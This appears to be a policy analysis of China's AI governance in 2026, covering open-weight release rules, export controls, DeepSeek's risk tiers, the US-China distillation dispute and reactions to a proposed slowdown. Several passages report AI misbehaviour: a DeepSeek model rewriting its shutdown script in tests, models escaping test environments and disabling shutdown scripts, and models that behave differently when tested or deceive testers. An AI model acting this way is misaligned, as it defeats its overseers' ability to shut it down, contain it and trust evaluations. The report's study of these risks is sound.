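The Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) in October 2025. They set priorities for ministries but place no duties on companies. A single sentence covers AI governance, after a longer passage on spreading AI through the economy and taking the lead in its industrial uses. It calls on officials to improve laws, policies, application rules and ethical standards, the same four items Xi listed, in the same order, in his remarks to the Politburo in April 2025. A separate passage on national security lists AI with data, biology, space and other emerging fields in which China should build up its capabilities.

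China has no general AI law. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft for submission to the legislature, but the 2025 plan replaced it with a vaguer reference to legislation for the healthy development of AI. The amended Cybersecurity Law came out that autumn, so the legislature seems to have preferred adding a short clause to an existing statute over passing a new one. Xi's call for AI laws in Shanghai in July 2026 may revive plans for a general law. Kendra Schaefer, writing in the DigiChina forum, expects the near-term result to be more testing before release and stricter rules on what providers may publish. The CAC could introduce both without a new statute.

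### One open-weight release, step by step

Suppose a Chinese company trains a general-purpose model near the frontier. It wants to offer the model as a chatbot in China and publish the weights for anyone to download.

1. Training. The company needs no licence, and no rule sets a threshold of computing power. It must use lawfully obtained data. Under trial measures of 2023 on ethics review in science and technology, it needs an ethics committee of at least seven people if its AI research touches sensitive areas.
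2. The chatbot. The company runs the TC260 tests, files with the provincial office of the CAC and waits. Before approval it may not open the service to the public.
3. The weights. The 2023 measures regulate services, and a file on a download site is not obviously a service. The company has no clear duty to file before uploading it. Any business that later builds a public chatbot on the weights in China must file or register itself.
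4. Export. Since October 2026 the company has also had to consider the Ministry of Commerce, because foreigners can download the weights too. The ministry announced registration before export for a list of AI technologies, and DeepSeek and MiniMax completed it within a week, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports from an account linked to state television.
5. After release. The company labels its chatbot's output and reports incidents on its own network. It cannot recall the weights.

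Suppose the company's testers find, between the second and third steps, that the model can discover unknown flaws in widely used software and write code to exploit them. No binding rule on generative AI requires them to test for this ability or report it to the CAC. The Cybersecurity Law forbids supplying programs made specifically for breaking into networks. A prosecutor would struggle to apply that ban to a general-purpose model used mainly for office work and programming, but could much more easily apply it to a version fine-tuned for hacking.

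The export rules would matter more if the October draft became final. It would prohibit exporting technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Under Chinese trade law, an exporter needs a licence for restricted technology, and the ministry can refuse it. The draft also makes exceptions for open source, but accounts of them differ slightly. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) describes an exemption for technology that has "already entered the public domain" through open source or academic papers. *China won't stop its AI from going global* mentions automatic licensing for open-source releases. Most likely, the exemption covers models already on the internet,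 while a new release needs a registration or a licence that the ministry grants automatically. If so, the company in this example could probably still publish, unless officials classed the model as malicious-code technology.

Its remaining obligations would be informal. Officials could call and ask it to wait, and after the DiDi case few companies would refuse. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) is certain that Beijing can stop companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means". He infers that officials did not regard the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

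### Limits on open weights: decided, reported and rumoured

| Measure | Status in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Registration before exporting listed AI technologies | Decided, announced on 16 October |
| Export bans and licences for 23 AI technologies | Published as a draft; comments closed on 15 November |
| Export licences for frontier models, open or closed | Reported in July as under discussion |
| Keeping the most capable future models inside China | Reported as one option in the same talks |
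| Compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities before release | Expected by analysts; no published rule |
| A general ban on releasing weights | Speculation since January 2025 |

Closed-door talks on AI export controls began in June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce led them, and the participants included the NDRC, Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). Apart from reports of the meetings, the only text in circulation was an unofficial proposal from a round table of legal scholars. The consultancy RANE (2026), summarising a Reuters report of 7 July, says officials also raised the ideas of treating the theft or leak of Chinese model technology as an offence under the National Security Law and restricting the funding of AI start-ups. Later that month, Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part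 2*, listed model weights, training data and chip designs as candidates for control.

Observers disagreed about the motive from the start. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, points to growing concern over what Chinese models can do in a cyberattack. The timing supports that interpretation, since the US government had put export controls on Anthropic's newest models in June because of their hacking ability, though it later lifted them. RANE notes that Z.ai's GLM 5.2 was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. Webster, however, cites an assessment by American and British government testers that rated recent top Chinese models well behind on offensive cyber ability. Both assessments could be right, since finding vulnerabilities is only one part of an attack.

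The October draft is more informative than the July rumours. The Ministry of Commerce wants to prevent "the risk of losing control over technologies and their improper proliferation", in Xinhua's English, and gives attacks on infrastructure with AI-generated malicious code as an example of misuse. The first phrase uses "loss of control" in another sense, to mean Chinese officials losing control of Chinese know-how.

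The list itself supports the same reading. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. These criteria depend on where a model's data came from and whom it serves, so a model would not be covered merely for being highly capable in virology. The draft also restricts exports of technology for designing advanced chips and for several ways of making solar cells. Cui Fan, a trade scholar, told the newspaper that updating the list helps stop others from "cherry-picking" Chinese technology. The items on malicious code and vulnerabilities are the main evidence that safety also played a part.

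The draft excludes access through an online interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). That exclusion fits either motive, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers can both protect its secrets and cut off a dangerous user. The favourable treatment of open source fits neither motive very well, because publishing a model's weights gives away the technology and makes it available to dangerous users. The leadership probably favours open source because it still values the influence it brings. In the week of the DeepSeek and MiniMax registrations, The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reasonably concluded that Beijing was not stopping the release of open models but was making clear that it could.

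*China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that in July some analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent as models such as GLM 5.2 closed the gap. Webster doubts the popular theory that the trigger would be open models helping dissidents, because running the best models takes hardware worth millions of dollars, Chinese platforms check users' identities, and developers build some political discipline into the weights. He finds a cyber threat to Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. In September, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, possibly in part for commercial reasons. The weights were public by 22 October, days after the draft came out.

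### CnAISDA and the companies' own promises

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which leading Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 at the AI summit in Paris, describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Carnegie sees the launch as one sign that China had begun to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely. The words "research network" in its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) describe its role more accurately. It can bring researchers together and represent them abroad, but it cannot require a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

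The CAC has that power in practice and has spent most of its effort on content. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds that in both China and the United States, people who can evaluate frontier models often lack authority, while the officials with authority lack the capacity to evaluate them.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed commitments through an industry alliance to test their models and be open about risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) covers such commitments. A year later, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, looked for public safety frameworks at eight developers. It found one at each of the five American companies and none at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

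A developer that publishes no safety documents may still be doing safety work. Z.ai told the institute that it had a written policy of promptly notifying a regulator if tests put a model above its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, and that its safety teams had 20 to 30 technical staff. In September 2025 DIGITIMES, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that DeepSeek had quietly completed a frontier-risk evaluation of unknown scope. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange in Singapore said in the same article that American companies publish risk reports partly to raise money. Chinese companies have a reason to keep theirs private, because the authorities are vigilant and bad news could shake market confidence.

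DeepSeek changed course on 3 December 2026 by publishing a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The summary, as quoted in 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), states that frontier models may already show the potential for systemic consequences. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. About a week earlier, Concordia AI had found in a test that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of runs without the provider's safeguards and in 12 per cent with them.

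The policy separates approval for the online service from approval for publishing weights, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Before publishing, testers remove the external safeguards, which don't travel with the download, and test the model again in all four areas. They then place it in one of three tiers for each area:

- L1: weaker than the strongest open model. DeepSeek can publish the weights under its standard procedures.
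- L2: equal to or better than the strongest open model, but short of the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse its red lines, mitigate the risks, consider a phased release and obtain its ethics committee's approval.
- L3: level with the leading closed models or beyond them. DeepSeek can publish only if the analysis documents a sufficient margin below the red lines.

This is a stop condition, which TC260's framework lacks, and it applies to the decision that matters most for an open model. Oddly, the lowest tier depends on what other companies have already released. If a rival published the weights of a dangerous model, DeepSeek's equally dangerous model would still be L2, but a slightly weaker one would drop to L1. A dangerous model does add less harm when a similar one is already available, but if every developer followed this rule, one careless release would weaken the standard for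 all of them.

The red lines depend on expert judgement, not fixed numbers, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analyses for the top tier. According to 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the committee that decides has at least seven members from management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and outside experts join when necessary. Seven is also the minimum in the 2023 ethics-review measures, which suggests that the company built its voluntary policy on a type of committee already recognised in Chinese rules. 刘 reasonably doubts that anyone can yet know whether such promises will hold when safety and commercial interest conflict. DeepSeek says future model cards will confirm which risks it evaluated and why it chose to publish, so outsiders can at least check that part.

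### Do the rules reach frontier risk?

The best argument that Chinese law obliges developers to guard against catastrophic risks rests on how China regulates AI rather than on the wording of its laws. Unlike most countries, China has a regulator that examines generative AI services before public release and rejects some of them. In 2024, TC260 named self-copying models and biological weapons in the document on which those examinations are based. Adding questions about pathogens or exploits to the test bank would require a revised standard but no new legislation. A mandatory standard that includes emergency shutdown is being drafted, and the draft export list names malicious code. Chinese developers must consider what officials would tolerate, so they already have good reason to hold back a model that could take down a power grid.

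Critics can accept this view and still point out that the rules leave gaps where danger arises. The examinations miss models that a company uses only in its own laboratory, and they don't clearly cover weights posted for download. No binding Chinese rule specifies a dangerous capability that developers must test for before release, what result counts as failure, or which official they must then tell. Xiaomeng Lu judged in the DigiChina forum that China "imposes modest requirements on foundation models", which still holds for the rules in force by early December 2026.

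The critics have the better case on the current rules. On the level-of-commitment scale, China has reached the third level for political content and is approaching it for agents and for exports of certain cyber tools, while frontier capabilities remain at the second. The other side has a strong point about speed, because a regulator with a working review process can add a new requirement much faster than a government that would have to build the process first. But the CAC has had its review process since August 2023 and has known what to test for since at least February 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in August 2026 that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold, and in September that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological misuse. By then the regulator was naming these risks in public, but the test for companies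 filing with it still did not cover them.

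## The 2026 slowdown call and the talks with the United States

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of frontier AI, and Chinese officials had to respond. The call came twelve days before Xi was due to meet Donald Trump in Washington, while the two governments were arguing over copied models and trying to set up talks on AI.

### Geneva, Beijing and the conditions for a dialogue

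The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi had agreed to them in California. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a Chinese delegation drawn from several ministries. The ministry now coordinates AI policy through its arms control department, so Beijing seems to have treated the 2024 meeting mainly as a matter of relations with Washington.

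Each government then published its own account describing the talks as constructive. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry and repeated that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance. Neither account included a concrete result or a date for another meeting. The two sides held no second round before Biden left office, although Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

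Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026 by agreeing in principle to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. China's commerce ministry mentioned this agreement in one sentence of a September statement, summarised in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), but gave no date, agenda or level of seniority for the dialogue.

The year's first proposal for a pause came soon after the summit. On 4 June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned that AI systems might design and train their own successors within two years, and asked the major laboratories to slow down or pause. A Fudan University centre in Shanghai pointed out in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share sale only days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. On 5 June Mao Ning,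 a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, told reporters that AI is not the exclusive domain of major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) describes the question only as one "related to AI", so Mao may not have been responding to Anthropic.

The tone had sharpened by 30 August, when Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, published conditions for the talks. The United States would first have to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The participants would also have to jointly distinguish real security threats from mere technological competition. The post was not a government text, but officials frequently use the account to signal their thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key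 US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

The first condition would be awkward for Beijing too if it applied to both countries. The audits would have to cover DeepSeek as well as Anthropic, and although Chinese regulators examine chatbots before release, no binding Chinese rule requires tests for dangerous frontier capabilities. The second condition is more reasonable, but the distillation dispute soon showed how hard it would be to meet.

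### Six companies and a dispute about copying

In distillation, a developer trains one AI model on the outputs of another. For example, it might send a stronger model a million programming problems and train its own model to give similar answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission, which the leading American companies forbid in their terms of use.

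On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused Chinese companies, in a joint advisory, of distilling American frontier models on an "industrial scale". They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to the Global Times report *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique but objected to the systematic extraction of restricted capabilities, which they said was narrowing the technology gap and could strengthen China's military and its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Chen and Li complain that the advisory contained no evidence.

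Chinese officials had already rejected similar accusations twice that year. In April, the Foreign Ministry called American claims about the intellectual property of AI laboratories "utterly groundless", according to CGTN's *China urges US to stop technological coercion, says spokesperson* (2026). In July, China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the charge that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling American models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). CSET, which translated the statement, noted that the ministry denied the distillation while also arguing that the practice is routine among companies in both countries.

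The September denial is similarly ambiguous, since it could be read as denying the distillation itself or only its scale. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegation of "industrial-scale" distillation as having no basis in fact or law. But it did not say that no Chinese company had trained on the outputs of American models, and it defended distillation as a neutral and useful method.

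Most of the statement attacks the United States, which the ministry accused of seeking a monopoly and suppressing competition. It also accused Washington of double standards, because American companies have disclosed that they distil Chinese models extensively. This last argument is weaker than it sounds, because Chinese developers publish their weights and mostly allow others to build on them, while the American companies forbid it. The ministry seems to have seen the problem, since it went on to attack the American terms of use, particularly their broad geographic restrictions, as an abuse of market power.

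The dispute matters for a slowdown because it concerns where Chinese progress comes from. If the American agencies are right and Chinese companies depend heavily on copying, a pause by the American laboratories would also slow the Chinese companies, because they would have no better models to copy. If the ministry is right and the progress comes from Chinese research, a pause by the Americans alone would mostly cause them to lose their lead. Beijing therefore had an interest in its denial being disbelieved, at least by Americans deciding whether to pause. Both accounts are probably partly true, and the proportions are hard to measure from outside.

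The ministry closed by saying China was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" with the United States on AI, but would take countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

### What Amodei asked for

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay that started the debate. He warned that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down, and he asked AI companies to limit how fast they advance their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed.

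In the same essay, Amodei asked the US government to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", as quoted in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He also asked it to act against chip smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He expected these steps, done well, to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quotes this prediction and also notes his view that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China.

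Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the newspaper that Amodei was contradicting himself by wanting both to cooperate with China and to hold it back. These aims don't strictly contradict each other, since a company that fears being overtaken will find it easier to slow down when it has a large lead, and governments often prefer to negotiate from strength. But Beijing has little reason to take the last step, because China would first have to accept weaker computing power and only then discuss a limit that might make its disadvantage permanent. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington wants it while restricting access to frontier computing.

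The US government had not adopted the proposal either. On 13 September Trump played down calls for the administration to step in and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Beijing was therefore responding to a group of company chiefs whose own president disagreed with them. China would have risked little by either refusing or accepting, because the US government had made no offer.

### The Foreign Ministry's two replies

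On Monday 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about Amodei's essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance" and that this served no one's interest. The only other remarks quoted in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) are that AI affects the well-being of all humanity and that all parties should promote its open and inclusive development. Guo did not mention a slowdown, chips or export controls in the quoted remarks.

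News agencies presented Beijing's reply differently. The Associated Press, in a report that ABC News carried, presented it as a response to Amodei's call to curb China's AI and described the chip controls. Xinhua presented the same words as a response to company chiefs who wanted to slow the technology down, and did not mention the chip controls. Readers of the Associated Press would conclude that Beijing had rejected containment, and readers of Xinhua that it had rejected the slowdown.

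Guo's wording gives some support to each reading. "Fearmongering" presumably refers to the predictions of catastrophe that Amodei gave as the reason to slow down. "Confrontation" fits the chip controls better. "Vicious competition" could mean American efforts to hold China back or the race between laboratories that Amodei wanted to restrain.

The next day a reporter asked Guo directly about the American calls for slowing AI and how China assessed the risks. Guo's answer, reported in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), was longer and milder. Guo said that AI was developing at "an incredible speed", which made it more important to strengthen safeguards promptly and "prevent it from getting out of control". Guo also repeated Xi's phrase about inherent and secondary risks, pointed to the new edition of TC260's framework, and said that no single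 country or company could find effective solutions on its own and that the work should take place at the UN.

The ministry criticised the alarm in Amodei's essay but took no position on the slowdown. It had no need to reject the chip controls again, since Chinese officials have opposed them for years and Xi had objected in July to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

The ministry may have left the question open because spokespeople do not make policy on matters of this size and Xi was about to meet Trump. Beijing may also have wanted to keep a slowdown available as something to trade. A less hopeful interpretation is that the ministry had no interest in the idea and saw no point in being the side that refused. The reference to UN governance fits that interpretation well, because sending a proposal to a body of 193 members is a polite way to postpone it. Guo's remarks on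 15 September are evidence against it, because he accepted two of Amodei's premises, that AI is moving very fast and that people could lose control of it, and an official who wanted to dismiss the whole subject would not have accepted either.

The state press was much blunter. In an editorial on 13 September, the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb China's AI development, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Beijing Daily's commentary *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) made the same charge that day, with "Cold War script" in its headline. It began by describing the essay as an apparent call for "anti-involution" (反内卷) in the AI industry, using the name of Beijing's own campaign against self-defeating competition among Chinese companies. Chinese readers would therefore have recognised the argument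 for slowing down together, even though the commentator thought it was a disguise.

The researchers the Global Times interviewed focused on Anthropic's financial motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued that Anthropic wanted to protect itself from cheap Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, said that a company gains policy influence and a higher valuation when people believe its technology will decide the fate of nations. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, so the suspicion is fair, but the warning could still be correct. Liu also said that long-term risks deserve serious attention.

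| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Subject | What the speaker rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 September | Commerce ministry | US advisory on distillation | The accusation |
| 13 September | Global Times editorial (not a government text) | Amodei's essay | The essay as a whole, as containment of China |
| 14 September | Foreign Ministry | Amodei's essay | "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition"; no measure named |
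| 15 September | Foreign Ministry | Calls to slow AI, and its risks | Solutions by a single country or company |
| 21 October | Commerce ministry | US ban on Chinese AI in federal agencies, and sanctions | Both measures |

### A misplaced quotation

Stan reported on the technology site The Next Web that China's commerce ministry had also attacked the essay, calling it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". If this were right, two ministries would have rejected Amodei's proposal, one in much harsher terms.

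This is almost certainly a mistake. On 9 September, three days before the essay appeared, the ministry had used nearly the same words about the American advisory on distillation, calling it further evidence of a pursuit of "technological hegemony". Stan cites the Global Times for the remark, but ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026), which summarises a Global Times report on the essay, connects the ministry's remarks to distillation, as does the Associated Press. Most likely the newspaper quoted the earlier statement as background, and Stan took it for a comment on Amodei. The Foreign Ministry is therefore the only ministry known to have answered the slowdown call.

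### New York, Washington and Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials met in New York on 20 September, four days before the planned summit. The United States proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents. The proposal was far more modest than Amodei had wanted, and it required neither side to slow down or give up any chips. The summit in Washington nevertheless ended without a formal agreement on AI.

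Relations over AI companies then got worse. In October the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese companies' AI products and imposed sanctions on Chinese companies over alleged trade secret theft. The commerce ministry objected to both on 21 October, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry's statement repeated Xi's July phrase about overstretching national security and promised "all necessary measures" to defend Chinese companies.

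But in the same statement the ministry asked Washington to carry out the "important consensus" of the two leaders and to "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism". Six weeks earlier it had written that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue. The word "mechanism" suggests that Beijing now believed the dialogue already existed, despite the missing agreement, and wanted to continue it during the quarrel over sanctions. Beijing might also have wanted to use the dialogue to complain about those sanctions, much as the Chinese delegation had done in Geneva.

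In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His tone had changed since September, when he told an American audience that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI contest. The subject was also narrower than in Beijing's statements, which refer to AI in general. A dialogue on superintelligence would centre on the most capable future systems and who can control them. In a dialogue on AI in general, Chinese negotiators could also bring up chip controls, the federal ban and distillation, and would have good reason to.

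Xi spoke about AI again on 18 and 19 November at the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which China hosted in Shenzhen. APEC's 21 members include the United States, but they decide by consensus and their declarations are not legally binding. Xi can use the summit to state principles or advertise Chinese cooperation to smaller economies. Any commitment to notify Washington of an accident or to limit a training run would have to come from the bilateral talks.

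### Why a warning is easier to agree on than a limit

TC260's latest framework describes models that escaped their test environments and broke into real outside systems. If an agent at a Chinese company did this and got into the computers of an American water utility, investigators in the United States would trace the intrusion to China and would probably suspect the Chinese state. If officials in Beijing could call a known contact in Washington within the hour to explain what had happened and how to stop the agent, the utility would recover sooner and the two governments would be less likely to retaliate over an accident. Both governments would want to be able to make that call, regardless of which is ahead in AI.

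A limit affects the two countries unequally, since a freeze would preserve the American lead and a higher ceiling would leave Chinese companies room to catch up. In exchange for a limit, China would probably ask for relief from chip controls. Amodei opposed such relief, and Washington has treated the controls as a matter of national security. A notification agreement avoids this bargaining because it does not change what either country may build.

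Cheating also matters less under an agreement to report accidents than under a limit on training. A government that isn't told about an accident is about as badly informed as it would have been without the agreement, whereas one that keeps to an agreed ceiling while the other secretly trains a model above it has given up its own progress for nothing. A limit therefore needs some way to check compliance, such as data centre inspections, which Chinese law makes hard to accept.

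The United States and the Soviet Union also started with the easier step. In September 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of accidents that might lead to a nuclear detonation, eight months before they signed their first limits on strategic weapons. This precedent is encouraging, but the parallel is loose because both sides knew what a nuclear detonation was, while China and the United States will probably disagree about what counts as an AI incident.

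Distillation would be the first test of what counts as an incident. The three American agencies issued their accusation as a cybersecurity advisory, so Washington might well want to include mass extraction of a model's capabilities. China's commerce ministry, which calls distillation a normal commercial matter, would refuse. The dispute would be over the line between security threats and technological competition, which Yuyuantantian wanted the two sides to draw together. The negotiators could leave distillation out of an agreement, but they would have to decide to do so.

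China's own documents suggest that Beijing could most easily accept an agreement on AI-driven cyberattacks. Its 2025 Action Plan proposed information sharing and emergency responses for AI safety threats, and in July 2026 the NDRC narrowed this to threats against networks. An agreement on cyberattacks would fit both texts, but a duty to report a model that had deceived its testers without harming anyone outside the laboratory would go beyond the NDRC's text.

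Such a duty would also need new domestic rules, because the CAC's incident-reporting rules do not cover a model that misbehaves in a test without causing damage. Officials in Beijing might never learn of such a case and so could not warn anyone. Someone in a third country could also modify an open-weight Chinese model and cause an accident that neither its developer nor the Chinese government knew about.

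Even a working channel helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to its defence minister. An AI agreement could reduce the risk of a refused call by making notification a legal duty. It would then reach the fourth level of commitment, binding the Chinese state towards another state, although it would not forbid any model or training run.

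## Openness to binding limits or diplomacy: the competing readings

By December 2026, Chinese leaders had publicly warned that AI could escape human control, but no Chinese rule or treaty capped how capable a model could become. Analysts who agree on both points disagree about how Beijing would respond if another government proposed a binding limit.

On the growing-concern reading, Chinese officials are increasingly worried about AI risks and will adopt binding rules as a result. On the diplomacy reading, the safety texts mostly serve to win support in developing countries, weaken the case for American controls and give Chinese companies time to catch up. On the conditional reading, the worry and the diplomacy are both real, and Beijing would accept limits on equal terms. Few analysts hold any of these readings without qualification, and several offer arguments for more than one.

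### A worry that could harden into rules

The growing-concern reading rests on three premises:

1. Official descriptions of extreme risks grow more precise each year, in documents meant mainly for Chinese readers.
2. Some of the people who worry about these risks now hold official positions.
3. Chinese regulators tend to turn voluntary frameworks into standards, and some standards into law.

Its conclusion is that Chinese developers will face binding rules on frontier risks, and that Beijing could then support similar rules abroad.

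Much of the evidence comes from Sheehan and Singer's study of TC260's second framework. They conceded that China weighs development more heavily than risk, but thought Beijing might be starting to give "real weight" to safety language that had been mostly symbolic. The evidence for the first premise has since become stronger. On 16 November 2026, a *Qiushi* article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Four months earlier, the same journal had published Wen Ping's essay, which treated AI as a tool without aims of its own. The November article may reflect only the journal's own view, however, and it does not call for slowing down.

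The best example for the second premise comes from Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's AI working group. Concordia AI reported that at the group's first meeting he suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. Two governments that wanted to enforce a common limit would need tests that both trusted.

Concordia AI's staff offer some of the most hopeful readings. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, wrote a *Time* article titled "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." His interview on *Chinese AI*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, covered paths to cooperation that included shared red lines and emergency protocols. His colleague Gabriel Wagner sees "more common ground than people might assume" between the Chinese government and Dario Amodei, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), which draws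 on interviews in *The Guardian*. The staff know the Chinese texts well, but Concordia AI also promotes cooperation on safety, so their hopeful reading is unsurprising.

Critics reasonably reply that officials can take a danger seriously without wanting a limit. Lily Kuo of the New York Times, in an article republished as The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), suggests that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI simply by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and detaining those responsible. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) likewise finds that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. An official who believes this would want emergency powers but see little point in capping training runs.

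The defenders can respond by citing TC260's latest framework, which describes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts. A blackout in China would also not stop copies of a Chinese open-weight model running in Frankfurt. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment warned in September that neither government appears ready for a real loss-of-control incident. All this suggests that officials' confidence is misplaced, but not that they have lost that confidence.

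Chinese companies' behaviour is a further difficulty. In September TC260 warned that recursive self-improvement might escape human control. By November Zhipu was saying it wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and no binding rule prevented this.

The argument's last step, from domestic rules to limits between states, is the weakest, and Sheehan does not rely on it. At a Brookings Institution event in October 2026, he described the best near-term outcome with Washington as "short of cooperation" but better than unbridled competition. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he recommended technical exchanges, for example on testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test. He argued that these could improve safety without immediately requiring binding restraints on both sides.

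### Friends in the South and time to catch up

Sceptics focus on what Beijing gains by talking about AI governance. In DigiChina's forum on Xi's Shanghai speech, Kendra Schaefer describes WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to push developing countries towards Chinese AI. In her view, Xi is betting that a Shanghai-based organisation will attract countries that cannot afford the best American models and are tired of following rules they did not write. She wants to see a broader range of members before she believes this is working.

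Johanna Costigan makes a related argument about the language of equality and sovereignty. She writes that Beijing no longer feels any need to be subtle about recruiting friends "not from the west, but from the far larger rest". Talk of equality and sovereignty also gives China an argument against American chip controls. Besides her doubts over Taiwan, Costigan thinks China's claim to still be part of the developing world becomes harder to believe as its economic power grows.

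The diplomacy reading also rests on an assumption about China's domestic motives. When Xi called in April 2025 for China to master advanced chips, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society interpreted it as a direct response to American policy. He thought the leadership probably saw falling behind on AI as an existential threat. A government with that fear would be reluctant to accept any limits before its companies had caught up.

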